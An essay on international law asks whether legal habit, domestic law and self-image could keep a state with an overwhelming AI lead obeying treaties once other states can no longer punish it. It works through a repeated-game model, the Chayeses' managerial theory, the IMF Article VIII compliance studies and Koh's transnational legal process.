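# Legal habit and self-image as reasons for an AI-dominant state to obey international law

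## What it means to obey international law when no one can punish a breach

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in dealing with one another. It governs borders, trade, diplomatic immunity, the treatment of prisoners and the use of force. No world government enforces it, and scholars have long disagreed about why states follow it anyway. Some point to the harm other states can do to a rule-breaker. Others point mainly to changes within the state, as rules become routine, enter domestic law and shape how the state sees itself. The best-known theories of this second kind are the managerial model of Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, Harold Koh's account of transnational legal process, and the acculturation theory of Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks.

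Advanced AI makes the disagreement matter in practice. If one state gained so large a lead in AI that the others could no longer hurt it, it would lose its outward reasons to obey, such as fear of punishment, and only inward ones, such as habit and self-image, would remain. Treaties about AI itself would face the same difficulty. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that an international regime of restraint likely needs credible deterrence, meaning that states must believe others will detect a violation and respond to it. The paper adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the deal. But even willing states could not enforce it if they lacked the means.

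### Treaties, custom and the missing enforcer

Most international law takes the form of treaties or custom. A treaty is a written agreement between states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out how states make, interpret and end such agreements. Its preamble describes good faith and *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept") as universally recognized principles.

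Customary law binds states without a signed text. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out the standard two-part test, which is that there must be a general practice and states must accept it as law. Lawyers call the second element *opinio juris*, and it separates law from good manners. States routinely lay out a red carpet for a visiting president, but nobody thinks the law requires it. The definition of custom therefore includes a claim about motives, that states act as they do partly because they believe they must.

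A company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, and bailiffs and police can enforce the judgment. States face no comparable enforcement. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and it has no police. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto these measures, including those against itself.

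Other states discourage breaches through *external sanctions*, which in the broad sense are any disadvantages that others impose in response. Some of these are legal, such as the remedy in Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention*. Under that article, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend the treaty, so the state in breach may lose what it was getting in return. States can also retaliate by imposing tariffs, freezing assets or, at the extreme, using force. Future partners may ask a state with a record of broken promises for more safeguards, or refuse to deal with it at all.

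States seem to follow international law most of the time, even without an enforcer. The American international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato thinks this sentence has held up better than any other about international law, and asks what would make it true. Several explanations fit equally well. Many rules require little that a state would not do anyway, and many others are backed by a credible threat. We can therefore infer very little from a high rate of compliance about what a state would do once the threat was gone.

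### A state that others cannot punish

A state is *AI-dominant* if its lead in AI is so large that other states cannot do it serious harm. No such state exists today. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of models from China, the next closest state. A rival seven months behind can still retaliate, withhold goods and withdraw from agreements.

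Whether an early lead could grow into dominance is unsettled. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) used simulations to study when a lead in artificial general intelligence lasts, and found two robust patterns. In one, technology spreads and frictions slow the leader's investment, so the follower catches up. In the other, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest lead compounds into extreme economic dominance. This feedback can come from deployment that generates more training data, or from profits that pay for more infrastructure, even if AI systems don't improve themselves.

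The military version of the idea is more demanding. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that it is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below disastrous levels, and several hard technical conditions would have to hold at once.

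AI dominance as defined above requires less, because states don't respond to ordinary breaches, such as breaking a fisheries treaty, with nuclear weapons. A state could be safe from the usual consequences of ordinary breaches and still fear a nuclear response to an attempt at conquest, so it may well become dominant in some areas of law and not in others. I think dominance is best treated as an assumption, which is useful because it removes one set of reasons for obeying the law and lets us examine the rest.

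Dominance removes only the consequences that depend on other states being able to respond later. Patell and Guest point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which works only if they will have later opportunities to impose consequences. A state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system or simply care less about how others treat it, and the damage to its reputation from breaking a promise abroad "could become negligible". They allow that reputation might still matter somewhat, since a state might prefer being an admired source of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this preference would be enough to make a promise credible.

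Other consequences of a breach arise inside the state, through law, procedure, conscience or self-image. Together they make up the *internal cost of breach*. Even without a strong rival abroad, a domestic court can block an unlawful act, voters can remove a leader, and officials can object, delay or resign, though none of this is guaranteed. Patell and Guest find it unclear whether American voters would want to punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, especially if the United States seemed to gain. They are writing about threats to another country's survival, however, and voters might react differently to a breach that hurt an ally or brought no visible benefit.

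Domestic legal procedures can also fail to cover the conduct that matters. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, a bill that Congress never passed, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. As Patell and Guest observe, a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end sooner. Secrecy further weakens the domestic consequences of a breach, because voters and courts cannot react to one they don't know about. In "extraordinary circumstances", an American president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders.

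### Koh's four relations between rule and conduct

Koh, an American legal scholar, distinguishes four ways that conduct can match a rule, using the English rule that drivers keep to the left. It is *coincidence* if drivers would keep left even without the law. It is *conformity* if they know the rule and follow it loosely when convenient, but feel little or no obligation. It is *compliance* if they accept the rule's influence to gain a reward, such as an insurance benefit, or to escape a punishment, such as a traffic ticket. It is *obedience* if they keep left because they have made the rule part of their own values.

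A traffic camera would record the same thing in all four cases. But if the police and the insurers disappeared, the complying driver would lose the reason for keeping left, while the obedient driver would still have one. The example is complicated by oncoming traffic, since anyone who drifts to the right still risks a crash. An AI-dominant state would be more like a driver in a tank, who does not have to worry about crashing.

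A state comes to obey an outside rule by making it part of its own law, procedures or values, a process Koh calls *internalization*. Other writers usually use "compliance" more broadly than Koh does, to mean acting as a rule requires, whatever the motive.

### The rationalist baseline

Rational-choice theorists model the external reasons for keeping an agreement as a repeated game. Two states have an agreement, and in each period each state keeps it or breaks it. Let R be the payoff per period while both keep it, T the payoff from breaking it once while the other side still keeps it, and P the payoff per period after that, when the other side is punishing the breach. In the standard case, T > R > P.

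A state multiplies next period's payoffs by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, to compare them with today's. A patient state values future payoffs almost as much as present ones, so its δ is close to 1. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a university handout, relates δ to an interest rate r through δ = 1/(1 + r).

Now suppose that each side follows the "grim trigger" strategy: cooperate until the other side defects, then never cooperate again. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, compares the average discounted payoffs. Keeping the deal yields R. Breaking it yields T once and P ever after, which averages to (1 − δ)T + δP. The state keeps the deal if

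R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The following numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured them for a real treaty. With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so even a very impatient state that discounts the future at 100% per period would keep its word. If the other side's power to punish shrinks until P = 2.8, the threshold rises to 2/2.2, about 0.91, and the state keeps the deal only if it discounts at 10% or less per period. At P = 3 the threshold reaches 1, which no discount factor below 1 can meet, so punishment no longer deters the state, however patient it is.

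Assuming grim trigger also makes cooperation look easier to sustain, because real states seldom punish forever. The handout's example of a milder strategy uses different payoffs (R = 2, T = 3, P = 1). With these payoffs, the threshold is again 0.5 if punishment is permanent, but rises to about 0.62 if punishment lasts only two periods.

Cooperation can break down before one state becomes dominant. *Repeated Games* explains that when players know which round is the last, both defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. If both sides foresaw a date after which one state would be beyond punishment, that date could work like a last round.

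The internal cost of breach enters as a further term, I. Let I stand for the whole of that cost, discounted to the moment of the breach, so that breaking the deal brings T − I in the first period. The condition for keeping the deal becomes

I ≥ (T − R) − [δ/(1 − δ)](R − P).

The last term is the value of all the future losses that others can inflict. When P = R, this term is zero, and the state keeps the deal only if I is at least T − R. With the numbers above, I must be at least 2. The state's patience no longer matters because there is no future punishment.

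| P | Lowest δ at which punishment alone is enough | Internal cost needed when δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 3 | none below 1 | 2 |
| 4 | none below 1 | 6 |

The bottom row covers a state that does better after the deal collapses than it did under the deal, perhaps because it can now take what it used to bargain for. Patience then weakens its reason to obey the law, since a patient state gives more weight to the lasting gain. Setting P equal to R is therefore a fairly mild way to model dominance.

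Patell and Guest describe two problems that fit this model. Their power shift problem is that costs which look large today may be trivial compared with the gains open to a state with powerful AI. In the model, T and P rise while I stays the same. Their type shift problem is that a state's intentions may change, either because its personnel change or because dominance itself makes aggression more tempting. That would lower I just when the state had come to depend on it.

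The American legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner hold that legal habit and self-image give states almost no reason to obey international law. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they explain the law as a product of states pursuing their own interests under a given distribution of power, and they deny that it leads states to act against those interests. They assume from the start that states have no preference for compliance as such, which leaves little room for habit or self-image. The success of their explanations in a world full of sanctions is weak evidence for this assumption, because the threat of punishment accounts for most compliance there anyway.

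*The Promise of International Law*, a review of the book, accepts the rational-choice frame but reaches a more hopeful result. It argues that rational states have reason to comply because they have reason to value a reputation for compliance. This is a serious reply for ordinary states. But reputation is an external sanction, and it restrains a state only while a bad one lowers P, so the argument loses its force for an AI-dominant state. Within this frame, both sides should then expect a breach wherever T exceeds R.

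The size of I must then be established from evidence about how states behave. I may also depend on the sanctions that have gone. A government lawyer's warning may influence ministers partly because they fear retaliation, and voters may dislike lawbreaking partly because it isolates their country. If so, I would shrink as P rose, and a state that seemed to follow the law from habit would turn out to have been complying, in Koh's narrow sense, all along. If the habit can outlast the threats that helped to form it, an AI-dominant state would start with whatever I it had built up in weaker years, and we would need to know how quickly that I declines.

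## Treaty routines and the managerial model

A state may keep a treaty because keeping it has become someone's job. Once a ministry has an office that applies the treaty, the office goes on applying it, and anyone who wants to stop has to make a case for stopping. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had held senior government posts, built a general account of treaty behaviour partly on this observation. Scholars call it the managerial model because it treats most breaches as problems for the parties to manage rather than as offences to punish.

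If the managerial model is right, an AI-dominant state would continue much of the compliance it practiced when it was weaker. The offices that handle compliance would still be open, and most of their work would go on without anybody asking what other states could do about a breach.

### A working assumption about states

The Chayeses hold that states have a general propensity to comply with their treaties. They call this a background assumption and say that no one can verify it. Henkin gave no data for his claim that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and the Chayeses doubt that anyone could collect the data. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score such a record. The rival claim, that states comply only when it serves their interests, is no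 easier to test, because an observer can nearly always find some interest that compliance served.

The Chayeses therefore choose the assumption that is more useful for improving compliance. If a theory holds that states respond only to military and economic interests, it leaves sanctions as the only tool, and sanctions are costly, hard to organize and seldom used. That is a sensible way for a treaty negotiator to choose. But all the states the Chayeses had in mind could hurt one another to some degree, so we can't infer from that assumption alone how a state that others cannot hurt would behave. Their three reasons for the assumption, which are efficiency, interests and norms, may still apply to such a state.

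### Efficiency, interests and norms

The efficiency argument for compliance rests on the effort that decisions require. "Decisions are not a free good", the Chayeses write, and governments save their analysts for urgent matters. By 1979 the United States had made 10,189 treaties and other international agreements, 88% of them since 1933. No government could keep reassessing whether each one still served its interests. Standard economics therefore favours following the existing rule unless there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed.

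Organization theory also supports this conclusion. Officials "satisfice", taking the first adequate answer from a familiar repertoire instead of searching for the best one. Bureaucracies treat a treaty as one more set of rules. Officials who dislike it usually argue about its meaning, and anyone who proposes to break it openly faces "a heavy burden of persuasion".

The argument from interests rests on how states make treaties. States need not sign treaties that do not suit them, and the Chayeses add that negotiation changes what states think their interests are. Before the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted an American position, then had to clear it with the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. A position cleared this way already takes account of many objections. The officials who negotiate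 a treaty may also have to run it later. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec recalled that early meetings under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) were like reunions of its drafters, who found it personally embarrassing to break rules they had helped to write.

The Chayeses admit that power matters here too. The United States sponsored more than ten years of negotiations on the law of the sea, and then a new administration found the result unacceptable. The United States broke no promise by staying out of the treaty, but a decade of bargaining and interagency work had not given the strongest state in the negotiations a lasting interest in the outcome.

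As for norms, the Chayeses think that states, like people, accept a duty to obey the law. Their main evidence, which they call circumstantial, is the care that governments put into treaty texts, which would make little sense if nobody expected to feel bound. But governments would also have reason to draft carefully if the wording decided when a partner may retaliate.

Their example of a norm at work has the same weakness. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The Chayeses argue that, without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have drawn a limited American response, whereas the same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility in all areas. This is a good argument that promises change how states react to one another, but the American reaction is an external sanction.

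### Why breaches happen, and how to manage them

The Chayeses think states seldom set out to break a treaty. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which there was a serious question of whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. The Chayeses trace most apparent breaches to ambiguity, limited capacity or the time that change takes.

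Treaties are ambiguous because drafters cannot foresee every case and often settle disputes with words that each side can read its own way. GATT, for example, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese steel, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to "volunteer" to limit their sales, so the United States imposed no official quota. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the agreement.

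A state's capacity to comply matters when a treaty requires it to change what other people do. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to change how power stations and drivers behave. Four years after states signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

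A state can appear to be violating a treaty when it still has time to comply. The START treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to cut their nuclear arsenals, so both could be above the final limits in the second year without breaching the treaty.

To address these causes, the Chayeses propose better dispute settlement for ambiguity, money and technical assistance for limited capacity, and transparency, through reporting and inspection, to help bring national policies into line over time. These measures all support persuasion, which they call "jawboning". Other parties ask a state to justify its conduct, and they remove its excuses one by one until it must either conform or openly flout the rule. The Chayeses call this "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

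Their leading example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border and pointed northeast across Siberia. The Soviet government said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. However, the United States had linked the radar to progress on further arms agreements, so Moscow had something to gain by giving way, and the case cannot show what persuasion alone would have achieved.

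The same treaty provides better evidence that leaving a treaty can hurt a government at home. The Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, but the accepted reading of the treaty did not allow it to develop and test one in full. It tried to reinterpret the treaty instead of withdrawing, which the Chayeses attribute to the domestic political damage withdrawal would have caused. Congress then insisted that tests follow the traditional reading, and the administration maintained that they did. This very powerful government faced resistance at home to leaving a treaty it disliked, but it also faced a nuclear-armed rival, so even this case does not isolate the effect of domestic politics.

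### The "new sovereignty"

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the book that grew out of the article, the Chayeses explained why states respond to persuasion. Sovereignty once meant freedom to act alone. They argued that it now consists largely of membership in good standing in the regimes, the sets of rules and institutions that govern trade, finance, security and the environment. A state that loses this standing also loses opportunities for growth and influence, and few states can withstand that loss.

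An episode in the earlier article shows how this pressure works. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Any member could opt out, but Japan, a major buyer, accepted the ban. The head of its environment agency supported accepting it "to avoid isolation in the international community". But the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and the other parties had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

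An AI-dominant state could ignore the threat of trade sanctions, and probably the loss of a conference. It would still have a practical reason to follow some rules that merely coordinate behaviour, such as those for air traffic, because nobody gains by flying a different pattern from everyone else, though it might be able to set those rules itself. Beyond such rules, good standing would matter only as far as its leaders and officials valued it for its own sake. The Chayeses' argument from need does not show that they would.

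### Habit as a separate mechanism

An official who follows a treaty to save time is still calculating, if only roughly. Ted Hopf (2010), in *The Logic of Habit in International Relations*, described a different mechanism, in which people respond to familiar situations without reflection, so they never consider whether a breach would be worthwhile. The two mechanisms can produce the same behavior for years, but the behavior should differ when incentives change. Officials drop a time-saving rule once a second look becomes worthwhile, whereas they may continue a habit after its original reward has gone.

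Psychologists have observed this in individuals. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave people either fresh or week-old popcorn. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, but in a meeting room they ate much less of the stale popcorn. The familiar surroundings kept the habit going without the reward.

*Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) followed students who moved to a new university. The students tended to keep habits such as exercising and reading a newspaper when the setting for those habits stayed similar. When the setting changed, their behaviour depended more on their intentions.

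A state's habits differ from a student's because they depend on staff, forms and procedures as well as on individual minds. But if the comparison holds even loosely, a change in setting would break a legal habit, while the loss of external sanctions alone would not. A fisheries official whose office, forms and foreign counterparts stayed the same might go on as before and hardly notice that the country had become dominant. Leaders deciding on war would be in a new situation, with new advisers and new weapons, so habit would give them little guidance.

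### Are the treaties too easy?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They give the example of a school board member who hears fifteen concerts in a district that cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music.

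States may choose treaties they will find easy to keep. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's *depth* by how much it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow treaty, so it takes little punishment to deter them. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that most treaties are shallow.

They illustrate the point with a repeated game in which two states each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the threat of a two-period return to high tariffs can support a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent return cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. That figure depends on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern holds wherever the temptation to cheat grows with the depth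 of the agreement.

Several historical cases fit the argument. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40% by 1985. GATT authorized retaliation only once in its history. When governments agreed on much deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they made retaliation automatic under the World Trade Organization unless every member objected.

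The arms control treaty START is also an awkward case for Downs and colleagues, because it cut warheads by 40% without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaty. This is fair, but it also exposes a weakness in the idea of depth. A treaty's depth is measured against what states would have done without it, and a critic who can adjust that baseline can make almost any treaty look shallow.

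Managerialists can also reply, as the Chayeses had already suggested in 1993, that a shallow treaty may be the first step towards a deep one. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues answer that most of the reductions came before the Protocol was ratified, and they cite research which concluded that it codified cuts polluters were already willing to make. But the Chayeses would expect negotiation to make states more willing, so the order of events doesn't show whether the talks produced that willingness or it already existed.

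Both sides cite the same success, the reduction of oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea did little good. A new rule then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. The Chayeses attribute this to a well-designed rule that is easy to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations depend on each other, because inspectors could enforce the rule only once a breach was visible.

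Under AI dominance, foreign port authorities might not dare to detain the leading state's ships. But its existing tankers would still have their separate tanks, and removing them would cost money. Compliance built into equipment can outlast the threat that produced it, at least until the equipment wears out.

The outlook for an AI-dominant state is less bleak than the tariff model suggests. The model requires a penalty as large as the gain from cheating, but that penalty can be domestic. Downs and colleagues list domestic law in the European Union among the ways to enforce a treaty. A dominant state could keep a deep treaty if the penalty at home for breaking it were large enough. Downs and colleagues also concede that technology, prices, domestic transitions and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they complain that policymakers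 know little about how to produce such changes on purpose.

The harder problem is that a treaty's depth can change after a state signs it. A weak state gives up little by promising not to do something it could not have done. If AI later makes the forbidden act easy and profitable, keeping the promise would require a real sacrifice. Dominance would therefore make some shallow treaties deep while removing the foreign penalties that deep treaties need.

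### Does signing change anything? The IMF evidence

Scholars have debated the effect of signing in most detail for Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign debt. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. The IMF gives no direct reward for it and has rarely punished breaches.

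Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used about 3,100 yearly observations of 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 to estimate the probability that a country restricted payments in a given year. The analysis allowed for economic growth, reserves, the balance of payments, swings in trade prices, IMF borrowing and the time since the last restriction. The estimated probability was 0.87 for a country that had not accepted Article VIII and 0.69 for an otherwise identical country that had. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

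Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that effects attributed to the treaty were due to the kind of state that joins it. The IMF encourages members to accept Article VIII once they have removed most of their restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. In those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed.

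To separate the two effects, von Stein jointly estimated three equations, for whether a state signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. The method accounts for unmeasured influences, such as a government's real commitment to open markets. Among signatories, the unmeasured factors that made signing more likely also made restrictions less likely, with a correlation of −0.53. Once these factors were accounted for, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. On this view, Article VIII mainly *screens* states, by admitting those that already intend to comply.

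Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that intends to comply when it signs may later face a crisis in which it would like to cheat. They also counted good behaviour before signature as a possible effect of the treaty, since a government may prepare for a promise it expects to make. Finally, they found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

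They then ran von Stein's model twice, once with the correction for unmeasured selection and once without it. These are the estimated reductions in the probability of restrictions, in percentage points:

| Years since last restriction | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The correction lowers the estimates by only a few points. The effect also collapses after the first two rows in both columns, so selection cannot explain the rapid decline. Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the disagreement to how each model handles the passage of time. They preferred to match signatories with similar non-signatories, which produced effects close to the original ones.

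Matching, however, can only allow for differences that researchers have measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the case with a method that allows for unmeasured differences with weaker assumptions than von Stein's. They found both screening and constraint. The constraint was smaller than Simmons had first estimated, but it lasted much longer.

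This is the best-supported reading of the dispute, and it modestly favours the managerial model, because signing a treaty does seem to change behaviour somewhat, even with little official punishment. But Simmons attributes the effect to markets. Investors and traders can take their business elsewhere when a government breaks its commitments, which is an external sanction. It would not affect a dominant state that did not need foreign capital.

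Two of Simmons's other results bear more directly on internal reasons to comply. Among states that had accepted Article VIII, those with a strong domestic rule of law were much less likely to breach it. Moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above it lowered the probability of a breach by 45 percentage points, while democracy made no measurable difference. Respect for law at home may carry over into foreign policy, or law-abiding governments may have more of a reputation to protect. The data cannot separate these explanations because the rule-of-law measure came from a firm that rates countries for investors.

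Simmons also suggests that restrictions become less likely the longer a country goes without them, because officials lose the means of controlling payments and businesses adapt to open markets. This would be a real internal obstacle to cheating, since a government would first have to rebuild the controls it had dismantled, though capable AI systems might make that quick and cheap.

### The three grounds under AI dominance

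An AI-dominant state would have fewer innocent reasons to break a treaty, because it would have the money and technical skill to carry out most obligations, often quickly. Some clauses would still be ambiguous, but the state could ask its partners what they meant before acting. A larger share of its breaches would therefore be deliberate, and the managerial tools work least well on those. Even the Chayeses, who play down coercion, make an exception for egregious violations.

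AI dominance would put pressure on the efficiency ground in two ways. The ground holds only while nobody has convincing evidence that circumstances have changed, and becoming dominant is about as large a change as a state can experience. It also assumes that recalculation takes a lot of effort. The Chayeses did not write about AI, but their argument implies that easier analysis would weaken routine compliance.

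Let p be the chance that a review of a treaty finds a breach worth making, G the gain from that breach and c the cost of the review. A government that considers only its own gain reviews the treaty if pG > c. Suppose that p is 1% and G is $10 million, so that a review is worth $100,000 on average. If the review requires a team of experts and costs $500,000, the government does not review the treaty. If an AI system can do it for $1,000, the government can review the treaty every year, along with thousands of others. These figures are invented, but they show how a state could move from routine to constant recalculation without any change in its values. Dominance would also make reviews more worthwhile by raising G, since other states could no longer take back part of the gain.

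The effect may be smaller in practice. Analysis is only part of the work of changing policy. Agencies still have to agree, and an official who wants to break a treaty still has to make the case for it, however easy the report was to produce. A better analysis might also reveal long-term benefits of the treaty that a hurried official would miss. And if compliance rests on habit in Hopf's sense, easier reviews matter only if somebody thinks of ordering one. The danger would be greatest in a government that routinely had AI systems search all its commitments for savings, because nobody would have to think of ordering a review.

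The interests ground would weaken for a different reason. States negotiate treaties under a particular balance of power, and the Chayeses say that when breaches become endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the parties' interests. Dominance could cause even a bargain that reflected those interests at signing to stop doing so. Von Stein similarly concluded that the Article VIII commitment has little power to constrain states once the conditions that led them to sign have changed.

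A dominant state might not need to break its treaties, because many allow amendment, reinterpretation or withdrawal, and weaker partners might accept whatever revision it proposed. Its compliance record could then stay excellent while the rules required less and less of it. Downs and colleagues argued that high compliance can reflect undemanding treaties, and a dominant state could also weaken the treaties it had already joined.

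Norms are the reason for compliance that dominance threatens least directly, since a duty to keep promises does not depend on how much effort analysis takes or on the balance of power. They are also the reason for which the Chayeses have the weakest evidence. The Chayeses do mention that treaties become part of the law of the land in the United States and many other countries, which could give the norm some force at home. A breach may then put a government at odds with its own courts and legislature as well as with foreign states.

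## How international rules enter domestic law and politics

A treaty can put a government at odds with its own courts only if somebody has brought the treaty into them. Koh's theory of *transnational legal process* explains how a rule that states agree on at a conference gets into statutes, judgments and office manuals. Koh thinks the Chayeses' account is right as far as it goes, but he regards it as a "horizontal" story about governments dealing with each other. He adds a "vertical" story in which campaigners, judges, legislators and civil servants carry rules down into a country's own law.

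An AI-dominant state could disregard foreign governments, but its own citizens could still sue it. Domestic law and politics therefore offer more hope of compliance without external sanctions than relations between states do.

### Interaction, interpretation and internalization

Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, divides the process into steps. The first is *interaction*, in which someone brings a dispute about a rule before a body that can declare what the law is. The body then gives its *interpretation* of the rule. The next step is *internalization*, in which whoever started the dispute presses the government to adopt this interpretation in its own law and procedures. If the government comes to treat the rule as its own obligation, it obeys the rule in Koh's narrow sense.

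Many of these disputes begin outside government. Koh calls the private people and groups who start them *norm entrepreneurs*. His early examples are William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, and Henri Dunant, who founded the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs look for allies in office, or *governmental norm sponsors*, such as President Jimmy Carter, and build networks of officials, academics and charities around an issue. They take their arguments to courts, legislatures, treaty bodies and international tribunals. Government lawyers and compliance offices then apply the results.

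The international ban on torture entered American law through court judgments and then a statute. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that an eighteenth-century American statute allowed the family of a Paraguayan torture victim to sue the Paraguayan official responsible. Human rights lawyers brought more such cases, and American courts repeatedly held that torture broke both international and American law. Congress drew on these judgments when it passed the Torture Victim Protection Act in the early 1990s. Koh reports that work on the act helped persuade sceptical officials to accept the UN convention against torture.

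Internalizing the ban on torture did not stop the United States from torturing prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it helped opponents at home challenge the practice. *Why Transnational Law Matters* (Koh, 2006) describes how Congress banned cruel treatment of anyone in American custody, and how President George W. Bush then said publicly that a president could not order torture. Americans still disputed whether the government had given up torture.

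Koh distinguishes three kinds of internalization. *Social* internalization occurs when a rule has so much public legitimacy that people generally follow it. *Political* internalization occurs when a country's leaders accept the rule and promote it as government policy. *Legal* internalization occurs when the rule enters domestic law through executive action, a statute or a court judgment. The three can occur decades apart. The United States led the drafting of the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not ratify it or write it into American law until 1988, long after the public had accepted that genocide was wrong.

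An election can quickly undo political internalization of an international rule by replacing the leaders who accepted it. A statute that adopts the rule stays in force until the legislature repeals it, but a court can narrow it. Public attitudes change more slowly, though most people have no view about most treaties.

Koh and his students met the problem with statutes in a lawsuit over Haitian refugees. Congress had written into American immigration law the Refugee Convention's ban on returning refugees to their persecutors. When the United States began sending back Haitians it had intercepted at sea, Koh's team sued, and in 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not apply outside American territory. International bodies condemned the policy, the Congressional Black Caucus and other African-American groups campaigned against it, and the government changed course in 1994. Haiti had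 no means of punishing the United States, so the case is some evidence that pressure at home can work without a strong foreign state behind it. However, American troops restored Haiti's elected president that autumn, which gave people less reason to flee and the American government an easier way to end the dispute.

### How repetition becomes routine

Koh thinks that repeated disputes change the way a government works. Legal advisers become responsible for checking policies against international rules. Agencies write standard procedures, much as companies do for workplace safety, and later procedures build on earlier ones. Obligations in different areas become linked, so a breach in one area causes trouble in others. Compliance becomes the default, and anyone who departs from it meets "frictions". Koh compares these patterns to riverbeds that channel a state's conduct.

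In one of his examples, the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida in November 1992 and began planning to send the passengers back to Haiti. US policy at the time was to return Haitians intercepted on the high seas but to give those who reached territorial waters a hearing on shore. In 1988 the United States had extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, the maximum under the modern law of the sea. After somebody pointed a senior Justice Department official to a 1988 legal opinion on the new limit, the Coast Guard consulted the State and Justice departments and brought the boat ashore.

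No foreign state had made any threat. The government had moved the line for other reasons, and the line protected people it wanted to turn away. But compliance was not automatic, because the Coast Guard was already planning the return when the opinion came up. This kind of default compliance depends on people who know the rules and are willing to interrupt plans that may break them.

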